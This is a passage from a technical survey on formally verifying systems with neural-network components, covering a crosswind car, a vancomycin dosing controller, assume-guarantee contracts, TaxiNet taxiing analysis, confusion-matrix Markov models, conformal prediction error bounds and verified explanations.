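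In the paper that introduced Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for linking these statements. They insert an extra lemma between the system proof and the network check: if a network satisfies the property in converted numbers, then the network combined with the conversion satisfies it in real units. Solvers for networks can't handle arbitrary conversion code, and theorem provers are poorly suited to properties that range over thousands of meaningless inputs. With Vehicle, a developer writes the property and the conversion once, in units that an expert on cars can read. The compiler then produces the training objective, the query for Marabou and the statement for the theorem prover.

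Daggitt and colleagues know of only one earlier project that split the problem this way, by Teuber and others, who joined the two halves with pen and paper. The car proof by Daggitt and colleagues exists in the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. All four versions take ψ(N) as an axiom or an assumption instead of re-proving it, which puts the compiler in the trusted base.

Missing brackets in the conversion are enough to cause a mismatch. The Agda file in the appendix has (x + 4)/8, but the printed Rocq file has x + 4/8, which by the usual order of operations only adds a half to x. A theorem proved from the Rocq version would concern a network receiving different inputs from those that Marabou checked.

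### Drug doses with no time limit

The car's model advances in steps, but drug levels in blood change continuously. The drug-dosing network of Daggitt and colleagues controls a device that gives vancomycin, an antibiotic. Its five inputs are the current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and its one output is the dose. They trained the network on the specification to show that a network can satisfy it. The Rocq proof about the rest of the system is roughly 1,200 lines long.

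The model treats the body as a single volume V, which absorbs the drug at rate ka and eliminates it at rate ke. A dose D adds the following concentration after time t:

D × ka / (V × (ka − ke)) × (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)).

The concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls. The network's property ψ requires that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak never exceeds the safe limit. The system proof assumes that each dose comes after the previous one has peaked. The contribution of all earlier doses therefore only falls after a new dose, so the total never exceeds the concentration at the moment of dosing plus the new peak. By ψ, that sum is within the limit, so the concentration is still in the permitted range when the next dose is due, and the argument repeats.

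The theorem covers any number of doses and any later time. According to Daggitt and colleagues, tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together by computing which states the system can reach rarely cover more than a few hundred steps.

The theorem is narrower with respect to patients. Daggitt and colleagues describe their proofs as parametric in the patient's data, and the Rocq argument does need little more than that the constants are positive and the two rates differ. But Marabou can only check ψ with actual numbers in it, and the generated file fixes them:

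| Constant | Value |
|---|---|
| Absorption rate ka | 4.5 |
| Elimination rate ke | 3.5 |
| Volume V | 10 |
| Safe concentration | 30 |
| Time between doses | 2 |

Absorption, elimination and volume are therefore the same for every patient. (The paper's example command swaps the absorption and elimination rates.) The network takes the patient's weight as an input, and the check covers weights from 50 to 100, but the model uses a volume of 10 for all of them.

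With these constants, each unit of drug raises the peak by about 0.0415, so ψ allows a dose of about 720 for a patient with no drug in the blood. In a patient with half the volume, the same dose would produce a peak of almost 60, about twice the limit. The network check would still be correct for the original constants, but it would not cover this patient. That would require another run of Marabou with this patient's constants, which the network might fail.

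The constants also make the unlimited horizon less demanding, because less than 1 per cent of the previous peak remains when the next dose is due, so doses hardly accumulate. The theorem assumes that temperature, white cell count, age and weight stay constant during treatment. The network check covers every combination of these values within its ranges, so the same induction should work for a patient whose temperature changes, but the published theorem does not include that case.

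Near the limit, the property checked on the network is slightly weaker than the one the system proof needs. The proof needs ψ at every concentration up to 30, and at exactly 30 the only acceptable dose is zero. Because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities, the generated file requires only that doses stay below 0.001 for concentrations above 29.7. Such a dose would raise the peak by about 0.00004. This is medically unimportant, but a formal proof has to account for it.

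### Contracts, refinement and composition

The car and the dosing device each have one network and one proof about the rest of the system. Systems with many components from different suppliers need general rules for combining guarantees. In *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) express rules of this kind as operations on sets.

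A behaviour is a complete record of how the quantities in a system change over time. A contract is a pair of sets (A, G), where A contains the behaviours that satisfy the assumption and G contains those that satisfy the guarantee. A component implements the contract if all its behaviours that lie in A also lie in G. This condition only restricts behaviours in A, so adding every behaviour outside A to G doesn't change which components implement the contract. The definitions below assume that G includes these behaviours.

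A contract can replace any contract it refines. Contract (A2, G2) refines (A1, G1) if A2 contains A1 and G2 lies inside G1, so the replacement assumes no more and guarantees no less. The crosswind network's contract assumes readings within 3.25 and guarantees a deviation below 1.25. A contract that assumes readings within 4 and guarantees a deviation below 1 refines it, so any network that implements the new contract can go into the car without a new system proof.

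A replacement network might have a deviation below 0.5, but only for readings within 2.5. Its contract does not refine the original, because it assumes more, but the car would still be safe. The induction now gives positions below 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.25, the readings stay within 2.5, and the assumption holds at every step. Refinement is sufficient for a safe replacement but not necessary, and without it the engineers would have to redo the system proof to find out whether the car is safe.

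Composition gives the contract of a system built from components that each implement their own:

G = G1 ∩ G2
A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ not (G1 ∩ G2)

The combined contract guarantees everything that the two components guarantee, and it assumes only what they do not supply to each other. Suppose the sensor's maker guarantees an error of at most 0.25 at temperatures between −10 and 40 degrees. The rest of the car assumes such an error, and a wind shift of at most 1, and guarantees that the car stays on the road. Whoever operates the complete car has to ensure the temperature and wind limits, but not the limit on the sensor error, because the sensor already guarantees it. The second part of the formula for A removes that requirement by admitting every behaviour in which some component breaks its guarantee, since components that implement their contracts never produce such behaviour.

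The same formula extends to any finite number of components. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the result as the strongest contract that follows from each component meeting its own contract.

Incer and colleagues also define a quotient, which gives the contract for a missing component. If the whole system must satisfy (A, G) and the existing part implements (A', G'), the missing component may assume both A and G'. It must guarantee both G, the system's guarantee, and A', the existing part's assumption. Finding ψ for a neural component is a problem of this kind, although Daggitt and colleagues worked out both of their properties from the physics. Sets of behaviours are usually infinite, so a computer can't list them. The tool described in *Pacti* (2023) represents them by constraints on named variables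 and computes the operations on those constraints.

### When circular assumptions are legitimate

The crosswind argument looks circular. The network's output is acceptable because the readings are in range, the readings are in range because the car is on the road, and the car is on the road because the network's output was acceptable. Whether this proves anything depends on whether the last step refers to an earlier output than the first.

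*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) illustrates this with two processes. One repeatedly copies the value of d into c, the other copies c into d, and both values start at 0. The first process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is. Together they keep both values at 0. If either value ever changed, the process that made the first change would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held.

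Now let the first process guarantee that c eventually becomes 1, assuming that d eventually does, and let the second guarantee that d eventually becomes 1, assuming that c does. Both processes meet these contracts too, because each copies a 1 if one arrives. But no 1 ever arrives, so both values stay at 0 forever. The argument about a first violation doesn't work here, because a guarantee that a value "eventually" becomes 1 is not violated at any particular moment.

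A safety property is one that can only fail at some definite moment. Staying on the road and never exceeding a given drug concentration are safety properties, but eventually curing an infection is not. For circular reasoning about safety properties, Abadi and Lamport use contracts under which the component meets its guarantee through step n + 1 if the environment meets the assumption through step n. The extra step lets the induction advance.

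In *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999), McMillan turns this into a rule for larger networks of dependencies. When properties depend on each other in a loop, at least one proof in the loop must establish its property at time t by assuming another only up to time t − 1. The rule also covers some "eventually" properties. In a processor that executes instructions out of order, an instruction may wait for another's result, which may depend on a third. McMillan could still prove that every instruction finishes, because the instruction that produces a result always enters the processor at least one time unit before the one that needs it, so the chain of waiting leads back in time and has to end.

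Without a condition of this kind, circular reasoning is unsound. Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (2003) gives a counterexample with two components that can do anything. Each has the contract "assuming the car stays on the road, the car stays on the road". Both implement it trivially, so the unrestricted rule would wrongly conclude that the car stays on the road. Maier also proves that a circular rule that examines components only one at a time cannot be both sound and applicable in every case where its conclusion is true. Some correct systems therefore need a proof that considers two components together.

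The crosswind car has the necessary delay, because a command computed from the current readings moves the car only at the next step. A perception system might lack this delay. Suppose a camera network's distance estimate is correct whenever the radar software's estimate in the same step is correct, and vice versa. These two contracts would hold even if both estimates were wrong by 50 metres.

### Combining proofs with tests and outside assumptions

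Many components have no proof, and some come from suppliers who provide only a data sheet. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts backed by different kinds of evidence. A contract can rest on a proof in Lean (another interactive theorem prover), on tests in simulation, or on an assumption that the user enters. For each contract, the tool records a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds in a simulated run, and the confidence in that bound. It then combines the contracts with operations like those above and prints the complete argument as a tree, including every assumption.

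The case study is a car with automatic emergency braking, which should never come within 5 metres of the car ahead. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the software uses the middle one of the three values. If two estimates are within 0.1 metres of the truth, the middle value is too, whatever the third one is. The argument has the following parts:

| Contract | Evidence | Probability |
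|---|---|---|
| Radar is accurate if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide | Assumed from the manufacturer | Treated as certain |
| Laser is accurate without rain or snow | Assumed from the manufacturer | Treated as certain |
| The filter outputs the middle value | Proof in Lean | Certain |
| Perception is accurate in all other conditions | Eight hours of simulation | At least 93.34% |
| The software brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | Proof in Lean | Certain |
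| Full braking slows the car by a stated amount | Assumed | At least 99% |
| The speedometer is exact | Assumed | Treated as certain |

The manufacturers' assumptions cover about 35 per cent of the simulated situations, so the tool counts perception as correct in those and simulates only the rest. The result is accurate perception in at least 95.59 per cent of runs. The brakes may fail in up to 1 per cent of runs, possibly different ones from those where perception fails, so the tool subtracts the whole 1 per cent. This leaves at least 94.59 per cent of runs in which both work, and the subtraction is valid even if the failures are related. The confidence in this figure is 99.8 per cent, the product of 99.9 per cent for perception and 99.9 per cent for the brakes. Multiplying the two confidence levels requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent.

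The conclusion is much weaker than the crosswind theorem. It allows the car to come too close in more than one simulated run in 20, at speeds up to 5.4 metres per second (about 19 kilometres per hour). Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and real roads to future work. Their example also contains no neural network. The camera, which stands in for a machine-learning system, returns the true distance plus a small random error.

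For comparison, Vin and colleagues report 91.55 per cent for testing without the manufacturers' guarantees, with the same time and confidence. They describe this as testing the system as a monolith, but only perception is tested as a whole. The argument in the appendix still combines that test with the same Lean proof about braking and the same assumptions about the brakes and the speedometer. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of splitting the perception contract, which is considerable, since the split version reached 93.27 per cent after 15 minutes.

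Part of that benefit is hard to explain. If the radar and laser meet their guarantees in the simulator, perception never fails in the conditions they cover, and both analyses should find about the same overall failure rate. In the published counts, perception failed in 220 of 3,594 runs (6.1 per cent) when tested as a whole. With the split, it failed in 197 of 5,519 runs (3.6 per cent), a total that includes the runs the tool counted as correct without simulating them. Samples of this size would rarely differ so much by chance. The simulated sensors may sometimes break the guarantees that the argument assumes, or the two analyses may have drawn different situations. It is unclear from the counts which explanation is right. About 2.5 of the 3 percentage points gained come from the difference in failure rates, and about 0.5 from more precise statistics.

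More simulation could not raise the system's guaranteed probability much. At the observed failure rate, it would approach 95.4 per cent with unlimited testing, and even perfect perception would leave it at 99 per cent because of the assumption about the brakes. Each uncertain contract subtracts its own failure probability, so longer chains give weaker guarantees. If each contract holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the guaranteed probability for the system is 90 per cent with ten contracts and zero with a hundred.

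## Assumptions about components that have no specification

The proof about the crosswind car assumes a sensor error of at most 0.25, which a sensor's maker could state on a data sheet. If a camera and a neural network supply the position instead, the same bound is not a property of the network alone, because the network's input is an image and doesn't include the true position. To check the bound, a solver would need a definition of the images that the camera can deliver from each position, and, as with most camera networks, nobody has one.

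TaxiNet, a much-studied example, is a network Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It has 24 layers and estimates two numbers from a camera picture: the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller steers according to these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture, so the system is a closed loop. The aircraft has simple requirements, to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it, but no such requirement exists for the network.

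The competition problems about the distance to a vehicle ahead replace the camera, which has no specification, with an image generator. Ladner and colleagues describe taxiing problems of the same kind, whose inputs are position and heading instead of pixels. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also replaces the camera with a learned model. It compares that model with held-out images for taxiing and emergency braking, but runs its verification procedure only on braking.

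The other methods leave the images out and work with the network's estimates. They derive which wrong estimates the rest of the system can tolerate, or they measure how wrong the estimates are in practice.

### Deriving the condition from the rest of the system

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analyse the taxiing system without its network. They write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the statement that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies A, that system also satisfies P. Their rule is:

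if ⟨A, M1, P⟩ and ⟨true, M2, A⟩, then ⟨true, M1 ∥ M2, P⟩.

Here M1 is the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, M2 is the camera and the network, and ∥ means the two run together. "True" in the first position means the statement needs no assumption. In words, if M1 is safe under assumption A, and M2 satisfies A, then the whole system is safe.

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest assumption A instead of having an engineer guess one. Every perception component that would keep the aircraft safe satisfies this assumption, and no others do. In the contract algebra of Incer and colleagues, the assumption is the contract for a missing component.

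Their coarsest model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line, and the heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The network can therefore give nine different estimates. At each step, the controller reads one and commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. Păsăreanu and colleagues first confirm that the aircraft stays safe when every estimate is correct, so any remaining danger comes from perception. They then let the estimates take any value at any time and compute the assumption in five steps:

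1. Combine M1 with an automaton that enters an error state when the aircraft violates P, and hide every event outside a chosen interface.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If a state can lead to an error through a step that no estimate could prevent, treat it as an error too.
3. Merge the states that an observer of the interface could not tell apart. A merged state counts as an error if any of its members does.
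4. Add the sequences of events that M1 never produces, and place no restriction on them.
5. Delete the error state and every transition into it. What remains is the assumption.

If the interface includes both the true and the estimated positions, the result yields local rules for the network. One of them covers an aircraft that is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right of the line and pointing right. The network must then give one of three estimates:

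- near the centre, pointing right;
- right of the centre, pointing straight;
- right of the centre, pointing right.

Only the last is correct. The rule accepts the others because the controller turns left in response to all three, and turning left is the only safe command in that position. So an estimate can place an aircraft near the centre line when it is really 7 metres away and still cause no harm at that step. When the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, all nine estimates are safe for one step. The rule is looser than a requirement that estimates be accurate, and testers can apply it to any image for which they know the aircraft's true position.

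A running aircraft doesn't know its true position, which is why it has a network. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second assumption whose interface contains only the estimates. It is stricter, because it has to rule out any sequence of estimates that might be unsafe. Its size grows slowly as the grid becomes finer:

| Cells across the taxiway | Possible estimates | States of controller and dynamics | States of the assumption | Time |
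|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The seven states in the first row correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The aircraft starts centred and straight, the estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine every later position. The assumption's state therefore gives the aircraft's position and heading by dead reckoning, which is correct only while the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts.

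A network that ignores the camera and always reports "centred, straight" satisfies the weakest assumption, because the controller then always goes straight and the modelled aircraft never leaves the line. A real aircraft would drift because of wind or uneven tyres, and would never correct its course. This network breaks the local rules, since "centred, straight" is not one of the three estimates allowed at the right-hand side. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that obeys all the local rules also satisfies the assumption, but this example shows that the converse is false.

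The second premise of the rule, ⟨true, M2, A⟩, remains unproved. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible because it would need a mathematical model of the camera and its surroundings. The method produces a network requirement that Boeing's engineers could not write directly, and a runtime monitor that aborts as soon as a sequence of estimates violates the assumption. In the model, the monitored aircraft never reaches an error state.

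But the monitor will eventually abort. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated from 11,108 images how often the network gives each estimate, and found that the probability of a violation tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. In their published model, a centred, straight aircraft has a probability of 0.29 of receiving an estimate that makes it turn right. The next estimate then has a probability of 0.26 of falling outside the three acceptable ones. Including the smaller risk on the left, the monitor has about an 8 per cent chance of aborting within two steps. The probability of a violation keeps rising because the aircraft faces the same risk each time it returns to the centre. A violation is not an accident, but a taxiing system that keeps aborting needs a fallback controller and may be of little use.

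### Measuring the component

Those probabilities already describe the actual network instead of every possible one. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole analysis on such measurements. It starts with a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true state and a column for each estimate. Each entry counts how often the network gave that estimate in that state. Dividing each entry by its row total gives the probability of each estimate in that state.

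The controller turns each estimate into a command, and the dynamics turn the command into a next state. Adding the probabilities of all estimates that lead to the same next state gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The chain for the taxiing system has 15 ordinary states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings, and an error state that the aircraft cannot leave. It contains no images, so its size doesn't depend on the size of the network.

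Watson and colleagues divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The errors in the dark images were also skewed in one direction. When the aircraft was centred and straight, the network classified 499 dark images correctly and 621 as "centred, pointing left". The corresponding counts for bright images were 964 and 44. In darkness, the controller would therefore often steer right when the aircraft should have gone straight.

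A scenario in this analysis is 20 steps under one kind of lighting. The table gives the worst-case probability that the aircraft reaches the error state during two successive scenarios. The aircraft has the stated start with a probability of at least 0.9, and may start anywhere otherwise:

| Lighting | Start centred and straight | Start at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
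| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 | 0.399 |

The last row uses a single matrix for all the images, which amounts to choosing the lighting at random again at every step. For a centred start, its pooled figure of 0.307 is ten times the figure for bright light and little more than half the figure for darkness. If half of all aircraft taxied in bright light throughout and half in darkness, at most 29 per cent of runs would end in an error, so the pooled figure is close to the overall average. But it does not show that nearly all the errors happen in the dark. With separate figures, an operator could decide to use the system only in bright light, which the pooled figure gives no reason to do.

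Often nobody knows in advance how many scenarios a journey will contain, or in what order. If each scenario fails with probability at most ε, then k of them fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

This formula needs a condition on where each scenario leaves the aircraft. An error-free scenario might end with the aircraft near the edge, which would make the next one more dangerous. Watson and colleagues therefore require a condition φ on the starting probabilities such that, whenever φ holds, the probability of failure is at most ε and the runs that survive satisfy φ again at the end.

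They illustrate this with a system that has two working states:

| Start of the scenario | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Let φ be the condition that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst permitted start puts 0.7 on state 1 and 0.3 on state 2, and fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The paper gives 0.15, which is too low for this start. Among the runs that survive, the two states have probabilities 0.58 and 0.42, which satisfy φ. φ also holds among the survivors of every other permitted start. The bound therefore applies with ε = 0.17, and a sequence of ten scenarios fails with a probability of at most about 84 per cent.

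For TaxiNet in bright light, Watson and colleagues found a suitable φ for ε = 0.01. The bound is about 10 per cent after ten scenarios and 63 per cent after a hundred. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, they used ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52 per cent after two scenarios and 84 per cent after five. The two-scenario bound is lower than the 0.551 in the table because φ excludes some of the starts that the table allows. They warn that the models are highly simplified, so the trends are more informative than the exact probabilities.

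The entries of a confusion matrix are also estimates from limited data. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval. If a particular confusion never occurs in 100 images of a state, a 95 per cent interval for its probability still extends to 3.6 per cent. If the 95 per cent confidence must cover all 256 entries of a 16-by-16 matrix at once, the upper limit rises to 8.8 per cent.

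Scarbro and Mangal use these intervals in a shield, a program that blocks an action unless it is safe with a chosen probability for every matrix within the intervals. In simulated taxiing runs of 20 steps, the aircraft failed in 25.5 per cent of runs and got stuck with no permitted action in 21.5 per cent. A version that ignored the uncertainty in the matrix failed in 35.5 per cent and got stuck in 15.5 per cent. The shield's formal guarantee for this setting is much weaker than its simulated performance, because a probability of 0.9 at each step guarantees only a 12 per cent chance of staying safe for all 20 steps.

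### When one error makes the next more likely

The Markov chain depends on the assumption, stated in Watson and colleagues' conclusion, that the current state and lighting alone determine the probabilities of the estimates. Once the state and lighting are known, a wrong estimate at one step doesn't make one at the next step any more likely.

Suppose a network is wrong on 1 per cent of images, and the system can tolerate two successive wrong estimates but not three. If the errors are independent, the probability that three given estimates in a row are all wrong is

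0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose the errors come from a dirty lens. The lens is dirty on 1 per cent of trips, and while it is dirty every estimate is wrong. The network is still wrong on 1 per cent of images, but three given estimates in a row are all wrong with probability 0.01. This risk is 10,000 times what it would be if the errors were independent, although the accuracy is the same and the confusion matrix may be too.

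Real errors usually lie between these extremes. If a wrong estimate follows another wrong one with probability r, three wrong estimates in a row have probability 0.01 × r², which is one in 400 when r = 0.5. Testers need consecutive images from the same trip to measure r, because a shuffled test set doesn't preserve their order.

In the coarse taxiing model, two consecutive errors can steer a centred aircraft past its permitted heading. If the network wrongly outputs "left of centre, straight", the controller turns right, and the aircraft is still safe. If the network repeats that output at the next step, the controller turns right again and the aircraft exceeds the limit. A lasting fault is therefore more dangerous here than a random one of the same frequency.

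Pooling the bright and dark images makes the same mistake on a larger scale, since darkness lasts for many steps. Watson and colleagues avoid it by giving each lighting condition its own matrix and keeping the condition fixed for 20 steps. A dirty lens could also have its own matrix, but only if someone has thought of it and collected images through one. Within each condition, the model still treats successive errors as independent.

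### Bounding the error over a whole run

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on a future error. Applied to complete runs, it needs no model of how one error leads to another. Engineers run the system N times with equipment that records the true state, and note the largest perception error in each run. Call these numbers the calibration scores. Choose a permitted failure probability α, and let q be the score in position

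⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the scores are in increasing order, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is that the largest error S in a new run satisfies

Pr(S ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. With 19 runs, q is the largest score, and with fewer than 19 the method gives no finite bound.

The proof assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new run's score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the lowest 95 of 100 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on how the network works. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive steps of one run generally are not, because each image resembles the one before.

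*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as one sample, so errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. The alternative is to bound the error separately at each step and divide α among the steps. For a run of 90 steps and an overall α of 0.05, this would need at least 1,799 calibration runs to give any finite bound.

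A bound of this kind can replace the sensor limit in a proof. Suppose the crosswind car used a camera network, and calibration on one-hour drives gave q = 0.25 for α = 0.05. The induction would then show that the car stays on the road in at least 95 per cent of such drives, provided the wind stays within its limit. The original theorem had no time limit, but this result covers only drives as long as the calibration drives.

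Geng and colleagues combine the two kinds of reasoning. They describe the network's output as the correct value plus an error, without analysing the network itself. Conformal prediction bounds the error, and the program Verisig computes a set that contains every state the system can reach if the error stays within that bound. The true run stays inside this set with probability at least 1 − α.

A single bound for all situations can be too large to prove anything, because a network that is accurate on a straight road may be poor near a corner. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced separate bounds for different regions of the state space. Geng and colleagues extended this by also dividing the total failure probability α among the regions. If three regions have failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, all three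 bounds hold throughout a run with probability at least 0.95.

One test was Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to roll back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the total width of the computed sets was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best method that varied the bound over time. The verification time rose from 48 to 256 hours. In a second test, a model racing car took a corner using a laser scanner. Most versions of the method showed that the car stayed more than 20 centimetres from the walls, but each run lasted only five seconds.

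In the Mountain Car tests, the bounds held in 94.7 to 96.1 per cent of 2,000 new runs. A result slightly below 95 per cent is consistent with the guarantee, which averages over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn, so an unlucky set can give a bound that is somewhat too small. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stronger guarantee for independent runs, in which a second probability, δ, limits how often a calibration set can give too small a bound.

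The guarantee also averages over conditions. If 5 per cent of calibration runs take place in the dark, a 95 per cent bound could hold on every bright run and fail on every dark one. As with the earlier pooling problem, the remedy is to calibrate separately for each condition. Calibrating on whole runs can also leave dependence between runs. If engineers record 1,500 runs on 15 days, and the lens is either clean or dirty for a whole day, they have only 15 independent observations of the lens's state.

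A valid bound may still be of little practical use. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applied conformal prediction to a simulated taxiing system, keeping 15 per cent of the images for calibration. The perception component returns a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. When Scarbro and Mangal tested this method at the setting with the fewest failures, 12.5 per cent of runs failed, 85.5 per cent got stuck and only 2 per cent finished safely. At a lower confidence level, 25 per cent finished safely and nearly all the others failed. With the best of their own shields, 38 per cent of runs finished safely.

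### When the bound changes the controller

In a closed loop, the controller affects which images the network receives. Geng and colleagues therefore collect all their runs with the fixed controller that they later verify. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) explicitly makes the same assumption, that the calibration runs and the future run come from the same closed-loop process.

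Engineers who use the bound to improve the controller may therefore invalidate the bound. Suppose they measure a largest error of 1 metre and make the aircraft keep 1 metre further from the edge of the taxiway. The aircraft now follows different paths and the camera takes different pictures, so the network's largest error might be 1.3 metres. The calibration runs came from the old controller and do not represent the new one. Engineers could calibrate again, but if they then adjust the margin, the same problem returns.

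*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* addresses this by comparing the old and new scores under the same random events. In the simplest case, the change of controller provably never increases the largest error in a run by more than Δ. If that error was at most q in 95 per cent of runs under the old controller, it is at most q + Δ in at least 95 per cent of runs under the new one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise carries a guarantee from one controller to the next by calculating the worst shift that the update could cause. It notes that methods that keep adjusting their bounds as new data arrive can follow arbitrary shifts, but generally lose the probabilistic guarantee for the controller.

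Confusion matrices are less sensitive to a new controller. As Scarbro and Mangal explain, a new controller changes how often the aircraft visits each state, but not the probability of each estimate in a given state. The rows of the matrix therefore remain valid, and the engineers only have to recompute the Markov chain. This holds only if the states are detailed enough. If one cell of the grid covers 2.7 to 8 metres, and the new controller keeps the aircraft near 8 metres, the probabilities for that cell can change too.

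A change in the surroundings is harder to handle, because fog or a dirty lens alters the rows themselves. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes bounds that allow for such changes, provided that the new distribution lies within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. A larger permitted distance gives a wider bound. The distance needs a justification, which data from the old conditions alone cannot provide. The Mountain Car test used blurred images, which the network had not trained on, but the calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs. The test therefore measured a poor network under familiar conditions and does not show what happens when conditions change after calibration.

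Zheng and colleagues propose adding error bounds and condition-specific probabilities to the specification of the interface between a network and the software that uses it. The network's output would then include its uncertainty and the conditions in which that uncertainty estimate is valid. Outside those conditions, the component would output "unknown". For TaxiNet, the interface could give one set of probabilities for bright light and another for darkness. It would also need a way of determining which set applies. If another network classifies the lighting from the same camera, that network's errors need a bound as well.

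## What explaining a component establishes

An error bound limits how far a network's estimates can be from the true values, but it does not show how the network produces its estimates. Researchers try to explain how, and people often treat a good explanation as a reason to trust the network. Whether an explanation justifies that trust depends on how closely it matches the network and for which inputs.

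Let E be an explanation of a network N on a set of inputs D, meaning a simpler description of what N computes there. E might be a formula, a smaller network or a list of rules. It supports a proof about N if two conditions hold:

- for every x in D, N(x) and E(x) differ by at most ε;
- E meets the required property with a margin of ε.

If the property is N(x) ≤ c, the second condition means that E(x) ≤ c − ε. Then N(x) ≤ E(x) + ε ≤ c.

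The small network with output y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), for inputs between −1 and 1, has an explanation of this kind. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, y = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|). The second term is always between 0 and 1, so the explanation E = x1 + 0.5 is always within 0.5 of y. E is at most 1.5, so y is at most 2, the same bound as checking all four on-or-off cases gave.

The condition that Daggitt and colleagues place on the crosswind network has the same form, with E(s', s) = −2s' + s and a permitted difference below 1.25. If E steered the car, the car would stay within 1.75 units of the middle, which leaves a margin of exactly 1.25. This explanation came from the physics of the car, not from studying the network. It describes the network's output, which is all the proof requires, but not how the weights produce that output.

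E also does not have to be easy for a person to read. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes replacing a network with a reduced one that a solver can handle more easily. It also describes proving that results about the reduced network carry over to the original, which is the link that matters for verification.

### Which pixels settle one decision

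Some explanations concern a single decision. A formal abductive explanation is a set S of input features, such as pixels, that suffices to fix the network's answer on an input x. Let Ω be a set of permitted variations of x. The definition requires that

for every x' in Ω, if x' agrees with x on every feature in S, then f(x') has the required property.

The set of all features always guarantees the output, so only small sets are informative. A set is minimal if dropping any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no set with fewer features provides it. Suppose a network answers "stop" whenever at least one of two pixels is dark, and both are dark in a particular image. Each pixel alone is then a minimal explanation, and the definition gives no reason to choose one over the other.

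A program can use a verifier to find a minimal set by elimination. It starts with every pixel fixed, frees one, and uses the verifier to check whether the answer can now change. If so, the program fixes that pixel again before trying the next; otherwise it leaves the pixel free. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the whole computation as a series of robustness queries. The result depends on the order in which the pixels are tested. In the two-pixel image, the first pixel tested drops out of the explanation. The program also can't test the pixels separately and then free all those that passed, because each of the two would pass alone, but the answer could change with both free.

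Because one query per pixel is slow, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds to free many pixels together. The bounds give the correct label's lead over each rival and the most each pixel could reduce that lead. If the lead is 3 and three pixels could reduce it by 1, 1.5 and 1, the program can free the first two together but not all three. It then recomputes the bounds for the smaller set of remaining possibilities and tries again.

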